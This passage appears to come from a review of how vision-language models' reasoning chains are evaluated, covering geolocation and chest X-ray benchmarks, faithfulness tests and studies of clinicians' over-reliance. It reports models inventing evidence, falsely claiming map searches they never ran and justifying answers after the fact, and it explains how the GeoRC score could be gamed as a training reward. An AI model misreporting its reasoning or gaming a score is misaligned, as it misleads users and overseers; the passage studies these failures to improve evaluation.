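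The printed 95% confidence intervals don't match the table either. The experts' interval, 55.1 to 58.3, excludes their average of 53.9, and the intervals for eight of the nine VLMs also exclude the models' averages. The intervals probably come from an earlier round of scoring, with averages of about 56.7 for the experts, 43.7 for GPT-4.1 and 43.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap between experts and the best VLM was 13 points then and is just under 12 now, so the main finding holds. But Gemma's score rose by 6 points between the rounds, and the five proprietary models are within 2 points of each other, so their ranking isn't reliable.

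### Newer scores

All nine VLMs date from 2024 or 2025, and the newer ones were no better at this task. GPT-5 scored slightly below GPT-4.1, and Gemini 3 Pro slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Georgia Tech slides, Hays says the gap hasn't narrowed much over the last few generations.

*GeoGuesser Bench* (2026) covers newer models but scores only the locations they guess. Its best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 of 5,000 points on scenes from competitions, equivalent to an error of 207 km. The human score is 4,770 points, equivalent to 70 km, but it counts only the better of two players' guesses in each round.

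A newer system, GeoSkill, appears to beat the champions at giving evidence. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that GeoSkill scored an F1 of 60.3 on GeoRC, against the champions' 53.9. Instead of retraining its VLM, Qwen3.5-122B, GeoSkill retrieves up to seven short written rules for each image and has the VLM reason with them. Under one rule, Cyrillic script and dry steppe aren't enough to tell Kazakhstan from Kyrgyzstan, so the model should look for mountains and country-specific signs or number plates. The first 1,080 rules came from champions' chains. GPT-5.2 then added, merged and removed rules based on the system's failures.

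The score is probably not comparable with GeoRC's scores. Yang and colleagues give an F1 of 48.9 to GeoCLIP, which matches photographs with coordinates and doesn't write chains, and they don't explain what the judge was given to read. That F1 is higher than any VLM's in GeoRC's table. Their own VLM scored 56.9 without any rules, which would put it above the champions on this scale, and 57.6 with random rules. The relevant rules therefore added about 3 points, much less than the headline score suggests.

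The rules may also contain the test answers. Of the three datasets that Yang and colleagues use, only GeoRC has expert chains, and each rule records the game and round it came from. Yang and colleagues don't describe setting aside any scenes for testing. If the rules do come from GeoRC, the system could retrieve an expert's remark about the same scene it is explaining, which would raise its recall in particular. Their location results also look odd. Gemini 3 Flash came within 2,000 km on only 13% of GeoRC scenes, while Talreja and colleagues found that its predecessor named the right country 88% of the time.

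### Where the models' chains go wrong

Talreja and colleagues sort the errors in low-scoring chains into several types. The most instructive is misattribution, where a model treats a detail found in several countries as proof of one. For example, GPT-5 cited banana plants, simple overhead wiring and a small satellite dish in an Indonesian scene as typical of the rural Philippines. Experts more often use such a detail to keep several countries as candidates. In an article from Georgia Tech (2026), Casapu takes a white house with a red hipped roof as a sign of Spain or Portugal, and trees that look like eucalyptus as a sign of northern Portugal or Galicia. Casapu then chooses Spain because the signposts are flat and wide, which is common there but not in Portugal.

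Hallucinations can be very specific. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a distant industrial complex in a scene from India as a particular sugar factory in Nag Hammadi, Egypt, and described its blue roofs and smokestacks as a perfect match. Hays notes in the Georgia Tech article that invented attributes often fit the correct guess, another sign that models produce an answer first and justify it afterward. The Egyptian factory example also fits this account, since the invented evidence agreed with the wrong guess.

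False claims of tool use are easier to recognise. For an Australian scene, Qwen3-VL generated a statement that it had examined Google Earth and found the place in New Zealand's Canterbury region, around Featherston on the North Island. Canterbury is on the South Island, so a reader with a map could reject the statement without looking at the photograph.

Other statements are true but useless, such as Llama's output that a road is well maintained. Talreja and colleagues call this axiomatic irrelevance. A model can also read useful evidence correctly and then reason badly from it. Qwen3-VL read on a Swiss road sign that Sargans was 9 km away and concluded that the photograph was taken in Sargans.

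The missed details are mostly small or far away. Experts noticed yellow and black stripes on the end of a bridge in Panama and the black back of a distant sign in Brazil. In Norway, one expert made out the long dashes of a faint outer road line; the dashes in Sweden are shorter. On the South African road where all three players described the wooden pole, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the right country without mentioning poles. GPT-5 described the poles as typical of rural Australia and predicted Australia.

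Talreja and colleagues suspect that VLMs lose such details when they convert the image into tokens. To test this, they shrank two images from 2880 × 1546 pixels to 256 × 256. Gemma's guesses moved from North Dakota to Ukraine and from Vermont to the English Cotswolds, and in the second case its chain cited a red traffic bollard instead of a stop sign. People could still see the power lines and signs in the small versions. But these have 68 times fewer pixels, and two examples of shrunken images are weak evidence of what a model misses at full size.

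### Raising the score without better evidence

GeoRC's score doesn't treat all of these errors alike. Omissions lower recall, and an invented map search has no support in an expert's chain. Misattribution may not lower the score, because the guidelines tell human graders to judge the visible property and ignore whether the geographic claim is right. White outer lines "typical of Africa" count as agreeing with white outer lines "typical of the Middle East". By that rule, Gemini could earn credit for noticing the white post on the Czech road even though it took the post as proof of Germany.

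The score also penalises true evidence that the expert left out. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited pale granite outcrops in a scene it correctly placed in Uruguay. Diao's chain mentions exposed rocky hills, which would support this, but Casapu's describes dry land with shrubs, a eucalyptus plantation and wooden poles, which would support it much less. Gemini also described the poles as concrete. A judge that can't see the photograph can detect this disagreement but has to side with Casapu. Siding with the expert is usually safer, but some expert chains lead to the wrong country, and a model that placed such a scene correctly would probably lose points for it.

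Talreja and colleagues think it possible but unlikely that two entirely different sets of true statements would lead to the same country. Partial differences are clearly common, or the champions would agree more. For the 150 scenes that all three champions explained, a judge could compare each candidate statement with all three chains and keep the highest rating. This would penalise fewer true statements, though it would still miss valid clues that no champion mentioned.

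A model can also gain points by imitating the experts' habits. They cite infrastructure most, followed by vegetation and architecture, so a model that always describes poles and road lines will match them more often, whether or not it sees them clearly. A model can also raise its precision by splitting a good statement into several versions. If one statement earns 90 and another 0, precision is 45. Replacing the good one with three restatements, each worth 90, raises precision to 67.5 without adding any evidence. The judge's prompt has no rule against this, although the prompt for the image-based version includes an instruction to disregard repetition.

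These loopholes matter little for models that have never trained on the score, but they would matter a great deal if a developer used it as a reward in reinforcement learning. They would also matter a great deal when comparing a model's scores before and after fine-tuning on expert chains, because that training teaches both what to look for and how champions write. A stronger baseline would help to separate these two effects. A developer could give a text model the location and several of the expert's chains for other scenes, but no image, and have it write a chain in the same style. Only the points a fine-tuned VLM scored above that baseline would be good evidence that it had learned to find more in the photograph.

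## Testing whether the stated evidence is real and was used

GeoRC's score can't be used to tell whether a detail is in the photograph, or whether the model relied on it or added it afterwards. A second model can check whether the detail is real by comparing the chain with the image, but to find out whether it influenced the answer, a researcher has to change the detail and see whether the answer changes too.

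### Turning an explanation into questions

He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, propose two scores for an explained answer. The first, Visual Fidelity, measures how much of the explanation matches the image:

1. A language model writes yes-or-no questions about the visual details in the explanation, worded so that "yes" confirms the detail.
2. A second model, the verifier, answers each question from the image.
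3. The score is the share of questions that the verifier answers with "yes".

One of their examples asks what time of day a photograph shows. The right answer is afternoon, but the VLM answered noon, citing a clock on a building and the light and shadows as evidence that the sun was at its highest point. There is a clock in the photograph, but the shadows don't show the sun at its peak. The explanation scored 0.50.

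He and colleagues used GPT-4o for both steps and had three experts check 210 of its questions, which came from 100 explanations. About 95% of the questions were sound, as were 95% of the verifier's answers. The score is coarse because each explanation gets two questions on average. Longer chains give a finer score but more chances for error. At a 5% error rate, a chain with ten visual statements has a 40% chance of at least one wrong verdict. The experts checked questions about everyday photographs, and a verifier would probably make more mistakes with faint opacities in an X-ray. The questions also cover only visual details, so they would miss the map search that Gemini made up for the Ukrainian roadside.

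### Whether the evidence favours the chosen answer

True details can fit several answers equally well. He and colleagues' second score, Contrastiveness, measures how strongly the explanation implies the chosen answer compared with the alternatives. GPT-4o first masks every mention of a candidate answer in the explanation. It then turns each candidate into a sentence, such as "The photo reflects noon". An entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, estimates the probability $p_j$ that the masked explanation implies candidate $j$. If the VLM chose candidate 0,

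$$\text{Contrastiveness} = \frac{p_0}{\sum_j p_j}.$$

In the noon example, the probabilities are 0.01 for morning, 0.98 for noon and 0.72 for afternoon. They don't have to add up to 1, because the entailment model considers each sentence separately. The score is

$$\frac{0.98}{0.01 + 0.98 + 0.72} \approx 0.57.$$

The explanation supports afternoon almost as well as noon because it mentions a clock but not the time on it. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.50 × 0.57, or about 0.29.

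Contrastiveness needs to be used with Visual Fidelity, because the entailment model doesn't receive the image and an invented Ukrainian place name would raise the score. The ratio can also be high when the explanation only weakly supports the answer. An explanation that implied the chosen answer with a probability of 0.02 and every other answer with a probability of 0 would score the maximum of 1.

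### Separating right answers from wrong ones

He and colleagues calculated the scores for LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o on 500 questions from each of A-OKVQA, VizWiz and MMMU-Pro. VizWiz has photographs and questions from blind and low-vision people, and MMMU-Pro has exam questions from many subjects. The table gives the average score for right answers minus the average for wrong ones, so higher is better. Simulatability is an older score that measures only how strongly the explanation implies the chosen answer.

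| Score | A-OKVQA | VizWiz | MMMU-Pro | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 0.150 | 0.039 | 0.111 | 0.100 |
| Visual Fidelity | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.099 | 0.106 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.258 | −0.001 | 0.101 | 0.119 |
| Fidelity × Contrastiveness | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.126 | 0.161 |

The product performs best overall, but mostly because of its results on A-OKVQA. Contrastiveness is roughly simulatability with a comparison added, and the comparison helps only on A-OKVQA. VizWiz has no answer options, so GPT-4o had to generate the alternatives.

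For GPT-4o's own answers on VizWiz, the product was 0.08 lower for correct answers than for incorrect ones. He et al. attribute this mostly to the answer key. An annotator examined 20 GPT-4o answers that were marked wrong but had a fidelity above 0.9, and judged 12 of them valid. In one, GPT-4o answered "downtown Toronto" where the key had "tall buildings". The answer key can't be the whole explanation, because the other eight answers were wrong despite their high fidelity. Among 20 such answers from each model, 15 of Qwen's and 17 of LLaVA's really were wrong.

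An accurate description doesn't guarantee a right answer. When Visual Fidelity was treated as the probability that an answer was right, it was off by an average of 50 percentage points on MMMU-Pro, presumably because the models often described a figure correctly and then chose the wrong option. *DeFacto* (2025) calls correct evidence with a wrong answer "faithful incorrectness", but this combination doesn't show that the model used the evidence.

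A developer who only wants a warning of likely errors should also try the model's own confidence, which takes almost no effort to record. For LLaVA on A-OKVQA, the probability of the answer's first token was off by 5 points on average, compared with 16 for the product. On MMMU-Pro, the first-token probability was off by 36 points and the product by 14.

Neither score measures whether the evidence influenced the answer. On A-OKVQA and VizWiz, the models wrote their explanations only after answering. The scores may still help people decide when to trust a model, and He and colleagues tested this in a user study.

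### Checking a chain step by step

*CoRGI* (Yi and Shang, 2026) uses verification to revise the answer. A VLM first writes a reasoning chain, and a small classifier identifies which steps need checking against the image. Not all of them do, because only steps that read something from the image can be visually faithful or unfaithful, as *Journey Before Destination* (2025) points out. For each step that needs checking, an object detector selects a region of the image and a VLM describes it. The original VLM then receives the question, its chain and the descriptions, and answers again.

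Yi and Shang report higher accuracy for three VLMs on five benchmarks. On the VCR task of picking the right reason for an answer, LLaVA-1.6 gained 12.9 points and Gemma 3 gained 4.3. They mainly compare against models that answer without a chain, so these gains combine the effects of reasoning and checking. They also report gains over models that write a chain without checking it.

The CoRGI paper describes its method as filtering or correcting unsupported claims, but the final prompt still contains the whole original chain. A false step stays beside the description that contradicts it, and the VLM has to detect the conflict. The model that writes the description also receives the step it is supposed to check, which may lead it to confirm that step. Asking "What is on the bus stop?" would be safer than supplying the claim that the bus stop has Cyrillic lettering.

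### Changing the image

If a model says that it diagnosed fluid from the base of the right lung, removing the fluid from that region should change its answer. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, ran this test with yes-or-no questions about findings that experts had already marked with boxes. They kept a question only if it passed three checks:

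1. The VLM answered correctly.
2. The answer flipped after an image editor removed the finding from the marked region.
3. The answer stayed the same after the editor changed the rest of the image.

The third check matters because an answer that flips after any edit reveals nothing about the marked region.

For the questions that passed, Xiong and colleagues knew which region the answer depended on, so they could compare it with the region the model named when asked for its evidence. The average overlap was only 8.2%, 2.5% and 7.6% on three collections of X-rays. Another method scored higher, at 39%, 8% and 23%, even though it highlighted almost the whole image. The six models tested may be bad at writing coordinates, but a user can't tell whether a misplaced box is due to that or to the model misidentifying its evidence.

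Only 2.3% of questions passed all three checks for Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, and 4.9% for Lingshu, a medical model built on it. The models may still have used the finding in some of the questions that failed. Some of their answers were wrong to begin with, and the editor may have left traces of the disease. Some findings, such as an enlarged heart, also depend on more than one region.

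*Don't Just Look, Intervene* (Jojic, Li and Zhou, 2026) uses a similar intervention to label regions without human annotators. A segmentation model divides each image into objects, about seven on average. An image generator repaints each object, and two large Qwen models answer the question again several times. A region counts as important if repainting it makes correct answers less frequent. The final label keeps only the area that both models depend on. This method produced 2,019 labels from 5,000 questions.

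These labels mark what the two models are sensitive to, which, as Jojic and colleagues note, may differ from what a person would point at. Training on them improved accuracy more consistently than training on boxes from other models, but a model trained on a label that reflects a shortcut would learn the same shortcut. The repainting can also create evidence. The generator receives a list of things that would make the right answer false, so it could paint a second dog on an empty lawn and make the lawn look important for counting the dogs.

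### Changing the chain

Researchers can also edit the reasoning chain and leave the image unchanged. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal and Mahanta (2026) tested two medical VLMs this way, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on yes-or-no and other closed questions about radiology images. GPT-4o-mini changed one clinical detail in the model's own chain, such as "enlarged" to "normal", and worked out the answer the edited chain implied. Bhowal and Mahanta then counted how often the model switched to that answer.

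They presented the same edited text in several ways. In one version, the text took the place of the model's own reasoning, and the model only had to continue with an answer. In the others, the text came with the question under a label. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model adopted the answer the text implied.

| How the edited text appeared | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
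| As the model's own reasoning | 73.5 | 61.6 |
| As evidence, with an instruction to trust it | 33.3 | 55.9 |
| As evidence | 34.3 | 46.9 |
| As a senior radiologist's note | 24.2 | 46.1 |
| As a medical student's note | 24.0 | 42.5 |
| As "your own earlier finding" | 16.0 | 45.9 |

A paraphrase that changed no clinical detail altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the models responded to the content of the edits, not just the new wording. But the result depends heavily on the method. Testing LLaVA-Med only with labelled evidence would suggest that it mostly ignores its reasoning, while testing it only with the first version would suggest the opposite.

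In the labelled versions, when MedGemma was instructed to trust the text, one false detail turned 172 of its 374 correct answers into wrong ones. Replacing the scan with a grey rectangle raised the rate at which MedGemma changed its answer from 56% to 68%, so seeing the scan reduced the effect of the false text only a little.

The models responded least to edits that swapped left and right. Even when the edit was presented as the model's own reasoning, LLaVA-Med followed it in 5 of 29 cases and MedGemma in 18 of 38. The samples are small, but they suggest, as in Kayser's pneumonia example, that the side named in a model's reasoning is a poor guide to what produced its answer.

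Bhowal and Mahanta's test shows that a changed chain can override what the model took from the image. It does not establish their conclusion that a high-scoring model's chain is what produced its answer. A model could still settle on "yes" from the image, write a chain that agrees, and switch to "no" only when a researcher replaces that chain with a contradictory one. Cutting the chain short, as Sinha and colleagues and Yu and colleagues did, is a better test of whether the model had already settled on its answer.

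### When the evidence is a picture

Some VLMs zoom in on part of the image while reasoning and add the enlarged crop to their chain, so a user can see exactly what the model received. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. They either replaced the crop with one from the wrong place and kept the text, or kept the crop and had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the text. On V* Bench, which asks about small details in large photographs, the wrong crop lowered accuracy by 1.05 points for DeepEyes and 1.64 for Pixel-Reasoner, but neither drop was statistically significant. Mistakes in the text lowered accuracy by 13.09 and 8.20 points, respectively.

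Liu and colleagues infer that the models largely ignore the crops, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion because it keeps the text the model wrote after seeing the crop. If DeepEyes zooms in on a scarf and writes "the scarf is red", it can still answer from that text after the crop is replaced, even though it may have needed the crop to write the sentence. Testing whether the model used the crop would require replacing it and letting the model rewrite everything that follows.

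In a separate check, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o the original question and gave it only the crops. GPT-4o answered correctly for 59% of DeepEyes's cases and 41% of Pixel-Reasoner's, so a user often couldn't have confirmed the answer from the crops either. Training with a reward for crops that were small but sufficient to answer the question raised the figure to 76%. Wrong crops also mattered more after this training, lowering the model's accuracy by 3.7 points, but mistakes in the text still lowered it by 17.8.

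### Whether evidence supports the right answer

A model can respond to evidence and still apply it to the wrong thing. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a boy holding a blue umbrella and a woman holding a red one. A close-up of the woman's umbrella should make "red" more likely when the question is about her umbrella, but it shouldn't affect an answer about the boy's.

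The study measures this with two ratios: transfer, which should be high, and leakage, which should be low. Suppose a model is asked the color of the boy's umbrella and, without a close-up, gives "blue" a probability of 50% and "red" 30%. The right close-up raises "blue" to 70%, an effect of 20 points. The researchers then switch both the question and the close-up to the woman. If "red" is now at 43%, 13 points above its starting value, the transfer is 13/20 = 0.65. If "blue" is still 4 points above its starting value, the leakage is 4/20 = 0.20.

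The benchmark has 28,000 problems with two to five possible answers each. The table covers 960 of them, of which 707 allow the switch. The last two systems in the table add the same automatically extracted observations to the same Qwen model. Unconstrained fusion combines the observations freely, while RIVET, the study's own method, tracks which object each one describes.

| System | Accuracy | Transfer | Leakage |
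|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Reasoner | 71.0% | 0.427 | 0.253 |
| DeepEyes | 75.1% | 0.462 | 0.283 |
| Unconstrained fusion | 84.6% | 0.072 | 0.657 |
| RIVET | 83.3% | 0.651 | 0.205 |

Unconstrained fusion is the most accurate system, by 12 problems out of 960, but almost none of the evidence's effect moves to the new answer. When the researchers shuffled RIVET's record of which observation belongs to which object, its accuracy on the full test set fell by only 0.3 points, while transfer fell from 0.651 to 0.296. A developer who measured only accuracy would hardly notice that the observations were no longer matched to the right objects.

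The transfer figure compares answers to the new question with starting probabilities for the old one, so some of the rise in "red" may come from the question rather than the close-up. The study therefore adds a test with a fixed question, in which relevant evidence helped RIVET about as much as it helped a comparable system, while evidence about the wrong object affected RIVET about a third as much as it affected the other system. Both systems receive structured observations instead of free text, so the figures don't apply to written chains. The method could still be applied to them, for instance by checking whether "square concrete poles" still raises the probability of Ukraine when the poles are in a different photograph.

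### CheXOne's "causal support"

Zhang and colleagues report that radiologists found the reasoning chains of CheXOne, a chest X-ray model, factual and causally supportive of its answers. Five radiologists reviewed 250 cases in all, each with X-rays, a question, CheXOne's chain and its answer. They rated how strongly they agreed that the chain accurately describes the relevant findings and that it "logically and causally supports" the answer. On a scale from −10 (strong disagreement) to 10 (strong agreement), the averages were 4.9 and 4.3, both slightly below 5, which means "agree".

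The radiologists could judge whether the findings would justify the answer, but not whether the findings had produced it, because nobody changed the chain or the image to see if the answer changed. A fluent justification written after the fact could get the same rating. CheXOne's answers probably don't depend much on its chains, since it is nearly as accurate without them.

An automatic check of factuality gave a less favorable result. Zhang and colleagues extracted the clinical terms from each chain and calculated what share also appear in the radiologist's report. The average was 17.3%, the highest of the four models they compared. They call the measure stringent because reports leave out many details that a chain may correctly include. But it can also be too lenient. In their example, the tip of a catheter is in a neck vein according to the report, but in the large vein above the heart,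 where it normally belongs, according to the chain. "Catheter" and "tip" both count as matches, even though the chain omits the misplacement, which a doctor would need to correct.

Zhang and colleagues also measure self-consistency, which is high when CheXOne gives the same answer after differently worded chains. They reasonably treat this as a measure of robustness, but like Liang and colleagues' consistency measure, it isn't evidence that the chains affect the answers.

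### When the answer doesn't change

If a researcher hides the cited evidence and the answer stays the same, the model may not have used that evidence, or the image may contain several clues that are each sufficient. Painting over the concrete poles in the Ukrainian scene would leave the white houses with grey metal roofs, and a model that had used both might still answer Ukraine. Methods that hide one region at a time, as Jojic and colleagues' search does at first, can miss such clues. Hiding all the cited details together is a stronger test if the researcher also hides an equally large area elsewhere for comparison.

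Recording the probability of the answer also helps, because a drop from 95% to 70% shows that the poles mattered even though the model still names Ukraine.

A user can still check a single prediction after a negative result, but the result matters to whoever decides where to deploy the model. Suppose a model cites the air around a lung as evidence of pneumothorax, but hiding the air leaves the diagnosis unchanged, while hiding the chest drain reverses it. The explanation would be true for every patient who already has a drain. The model would be most likely to fail on patients with an untreated pneumothorax, and checking its correct explanations would not reveal this.

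## Whether explanations help people catch wrong predictions

Even a true and faithful explanation is of little use to people who can't tell from it whether the answer is right. People who take advice from a model can accept a wrong prediction (over-reliance) or reject a right one (under-reliance). Whether explanations reduce either mistake depends largely on how much work it takes to check them.

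### Checking has to be easier than solving

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Its main example is the question of whether a maze has a path through it. If an AI system answers only "yes", a person has to solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If the system also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall.

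Fok and Weld count a person and a system as successful only if together they do better than either does alone, so a weak decision-maker who copies a stronger system doesn't qualify. They list 29 tasks from earlier studies and judged that the explanations in 24 of them didn't allow verification. In 21 of those 24, the team did no better than its stronger member. In the other three it did do better, but it also did so when people saw only the system's answer and its confidence. The explanations in the remaining five tasks allowed verification, and all five teams succeeded. This classification fits all 29 results, but the results were already public when Fok and Weld made it. The same judgement from someone who didn't know the results would be stronger evidence.

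A photograph's predicted location is harder to verify than a path through a maze. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the system names the closest one and draws the route to it. A valid route to one exit doesn't show that the other two are farther away, so Fok and Weld expect the explanation to help only if it includes all three routes. Similarly, evidence in a photograph often fits the predicted location without ruling out others, as with the white post on a Czech road that Gemini took as proof that the photograph was from Germany.

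Fok and Weld call such explanations "plausible but wrong". A right answer can also come with a bad explanation, as when Gemini correctly answered Ukraine but cited a map search that never took place. A user who realizes the search was made up may reject the correct answer. A more careful user will conclude only that the explanation is worthless, and then has to locate the scene without help.

Fok and Weld list medical tasks among those where explanations usually don't let people verify a prediction. This is a little too sweeping for written reasoning chains, because some of their statements are much easier to check than others. Anyone with a ruler can check that a heart is more than half as wide as the chest, but confirming that a faint opacity suggests pneumonia takes nearly as much skill as making the diagnosis.

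### What a check is worth

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the argument with real mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They treat over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a correct answer. If checking an explanation is about as hard as doing the task, many people don't check.

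In their first experiment, 340 online workers had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone were in a pilot study. Half of the participants saw only the suggestion, and the other half also saw a highlighted path, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 × 50 cells but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 cells. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected an effect in the 25 × 25 mazes too, so the task apparently has to be quite hard before an explanation helps. In later experiments, they changed how hard the explanation was to use, for instance by replacing the highlighted path with written directions ("left, up, right"). Over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to follow.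 It also fell when they paid participants more for correct answers.

A rough calculation shows how this applies to an expert chain. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time, a check exposes 40% of its errors, and an undetected error costs the user an hour. On average, a check then saves

$$0.10 \times 0.40 \times 60 \text{ minutes} = 2.4 \text{ minutes}.$$

It makes sense to spend a few seconds looking for square concrete poles in a photograph, but not ten minutes finding out where such poles occur. If the model were wrong only 1% of the time, a check would save an average of 14 seconds. People therefore have less reason to check a more accurate model, even though each remaining error does just as much harm.

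The mazes are also an ideal case because each explanation either proved the suggestion right or contained a visible mistake. But a VLM can support a wrong diagnosis with statements that are all true, and no list of findings proves a diagnosis the way an unbroken path proves an exit.

Designers can instead make people think harder, for example by delaying the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures reduced over-reliance. But participants also accepted fewer correct suggestions, and they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

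### Errors caught and right answers lost

Explanations can help users catch wrong predictions and still make them less accurate overall, because users may also reject correct predictions. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and its explanations lead users to reject 40% of its wrong predictions and 5% of its right ones. Out of 100 predictions, users would reject 4 of the 10 wrong ones and 4.5 of the 90 right ones. They would judge 85.5 + 4 = 89.5 predictions correctly, compared with 90 if they had accepted everything.

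More generally, let $p$ be the model's accuracy, $c$ the share of wrong answers that users reject, and $f$ the share of right answers that they reject. Users judge

$$p(1-f) + (1-p)c$$

of the predictions correctly. This is better than always accepting if

$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The table keeps $c$ at 40% and $f$ at 5%, a ratio of 8, and changes only the model's accuracy.

| Model's accuracy | Judged correctly | Compared with always accepting | Ratio $c/f$ needed |
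|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.5% | +8.5 points | 2.3 |
| 80% | 84.0% | +4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 89.5% | −0.5 | 9 |
| 95% | 92.3% | −2.8 | 19 |

Researchers often include many wrong predictions in a user study because they need enough of them to measure how often people catch them. The same explanations will look much less useful with a model that is rarely wrong. Real users may also stop looking for errors if they seldom see one.

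Explanations can still be useful despite the half-point loss at 90% in this example, because the two mistakes rarely do equal harm. A missed pneumothorax, for instance, is surely worse than an unnecessary second look. At 90%, the explanations are worth having if accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.125 times as much harm as rejecting a right one (4.5 divided by 4).

Final accuracy also depends on what users do after rejecting an answer. Fok and Weld imagine a system that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations let people recognise every right answer. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% with it, and someone who is 50% accurate would reach 55%. In the 90% example, users reject 8.5 answers out of 100. If they replace a share $h$ of these with the right answer, their final accuracy is 85.5 + 8.5$h$, which exceeds 90 only if $h$ is above 53%. A radiologist could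 probably do this, but someone who has no idea where a photograph was taken could not, and would learn only that the model's answer is doubtful.

### A score beside the explanation

He and colleagues studied people who couldn't check the evidence at all. Participants saw a question about a photograph and a VLM's answer and explanation, but not the photograph, which put them in a similar position to a blind person using the model. They judged whether the answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to assess. Some also saw a quality score, such as the product of Visual Fidelity and Contrastiveness.

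The experiment used 100 questions each from A-OKVQA and VizWiz. For each dataset, 30 people in each condition made ten judgements each. On A-OKVQA, adding the combined score to the explanation raised the accuracy of participants' judgements by 11.1 percentage points. Over-reliance fell by 15.4 points and under-reliance by 5.3. The trends on VizWiz were similar.

These figures come from a balanced set of questions. If half of the answers were wrong, the two reductions would raise accuracy by (15.4 + 5.3)/2, or about 10.4 points. The remaining difference from 11.1 could come from the "unsure" responses, which He and colleagues excluded. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the same reductions would raise accuracy by

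$$0.1 \times 15.4 + 0.9 \times 5.3 \approx 6.3 \text{ points},$$

and most of that would come from rejecting fewer right answers.

All these gains are relative to seeing the explanation without a score. He and colleagues list no group that saw only the answer, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation with a score is better than no explanation. If the explanations alone made participants more likely to believe wrong answers, the score may only have offset that effect.

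The score might also have helped participants without the explanation. When He and colleagues showed the same number under a different name, such as a general "AI confidence", participants did about equally well. Random numbers didn't help in the same way, so participants benefited from the information in the score, but they seem to have used it as a general warning rather than as information about particular details. Testing a group that saw the answer and the score without any explanation would settle this, as would testing a group that saw the VLM's own confidence. For one of the three models, that confidence was a better guide to correctness on A-OKVQA than the combined score.

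A list of the details the verifier had and hadn't confirmed worked as well as the number, or slightly better. The list is closer to checkable evidence, although participants still had to trust the verifier model. A similar description of the rival answers that the explanation also supported made their judgements less accurate. He and colleagues recruited participants online and left extensive tests with blind and low-vision people to future work.

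### Clinicians trust written explanations too much

In medicine, the most informative experiment is in *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024). The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants decided whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time.

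Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions:

- the suggestion alone;
- the suggestion with a heatmap of the regions that mattered most to the system;
- the suggestion with a written explanation;
- the suggestion with both.

The written explanations came from a model that had learned from radiologists' explanations in routine reports, which are a kind of expert reasoning. The model's explanations described evidence such as the location, size and certainty of a finding. All four conditions used the same classifier, although participants believed they were working with four different systems. Three radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was.

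Averaged over all cases, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the conditions. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants who had only a text explanation were right 6.2 percentage points less often than with a heatmap and 7.3 points less often than with both. Text alone made them more likely to agree with suggestions in general, at 67.3% compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. This tendency helped them when the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor.

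The worst combination was a wrong suggestion with a comparatively accurate explanation. Participants then agreed with the wrong suggestion 10.1 points more often than when they saw no explanation, because true statements about the image made the false conclusion more credible. In one example, the system wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs, and the radiologists had rated its explanations highly.

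If training on expert chains makes a model's descriptions more accurate but its diagnoses no better, users may find the remaining errors harder to catch. That would be a serious problem for the approach. To prevent it, the chains would have to include features that distinguish one diagnosis from another, so that a wrong diagnosis would lack evidence that a reader expects to see.

Heatmaps and text worked best together. When accurate explanations came with right suggestions and poor ones with wrong suggestions, participants who saw both kinds of explanation were right 6.3 percentage points more often than those who saw neither. A heatmap may make the text easier to check by showing where to look, though Kayser and colleagues didn't test this. When accurate explanations came with wrong suggestions, or poor ones with right suggestions, the combination tended to make participants less accurate.

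Participants' preferences would have been a poor guide to which explanations helped them catch mistakes. On average, they ranked text alone first and heatmaps last, and they thought the heatmap system was 17% less accurate than the text system, although both made equally many mistakes. They also took longer with text, at 42.8 seconds per X-ray compared with 36.0 seconds without an explanation. This fits the argument about the effort of checking, because a clinician who wants to confirm a sentence about an opacity still has to read the X-ray.

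In his thesis, Kayser summarises the result as over-reliance that led to more diagnostic errors, which is true for the cases where the system was wrong but not for all cases together. Kayser and colleagues made many comparisons, and several differences are significant only at the 5% level. They preregistered the study, which limits the room for picking favourable results. The experiment predates the long reasoning chains of current medical VLMs, which give a reader more statements to check but take longer to read.

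### Faster reports from two chest X-ray models

The reader studies of NV-Reason-CXR and CheXOne are more recent but address a different question. Myronenko and colleagues had two radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience, report on ten X-rays, eight of them abnormal. The radiologists first dictated a report on each case without help. After a short distraction, they saw the case again with NV-Reason-CXR's list of abnormalities. After another distraction, they saw it with the model's full reasoning and a structured report that they could copy and edit.

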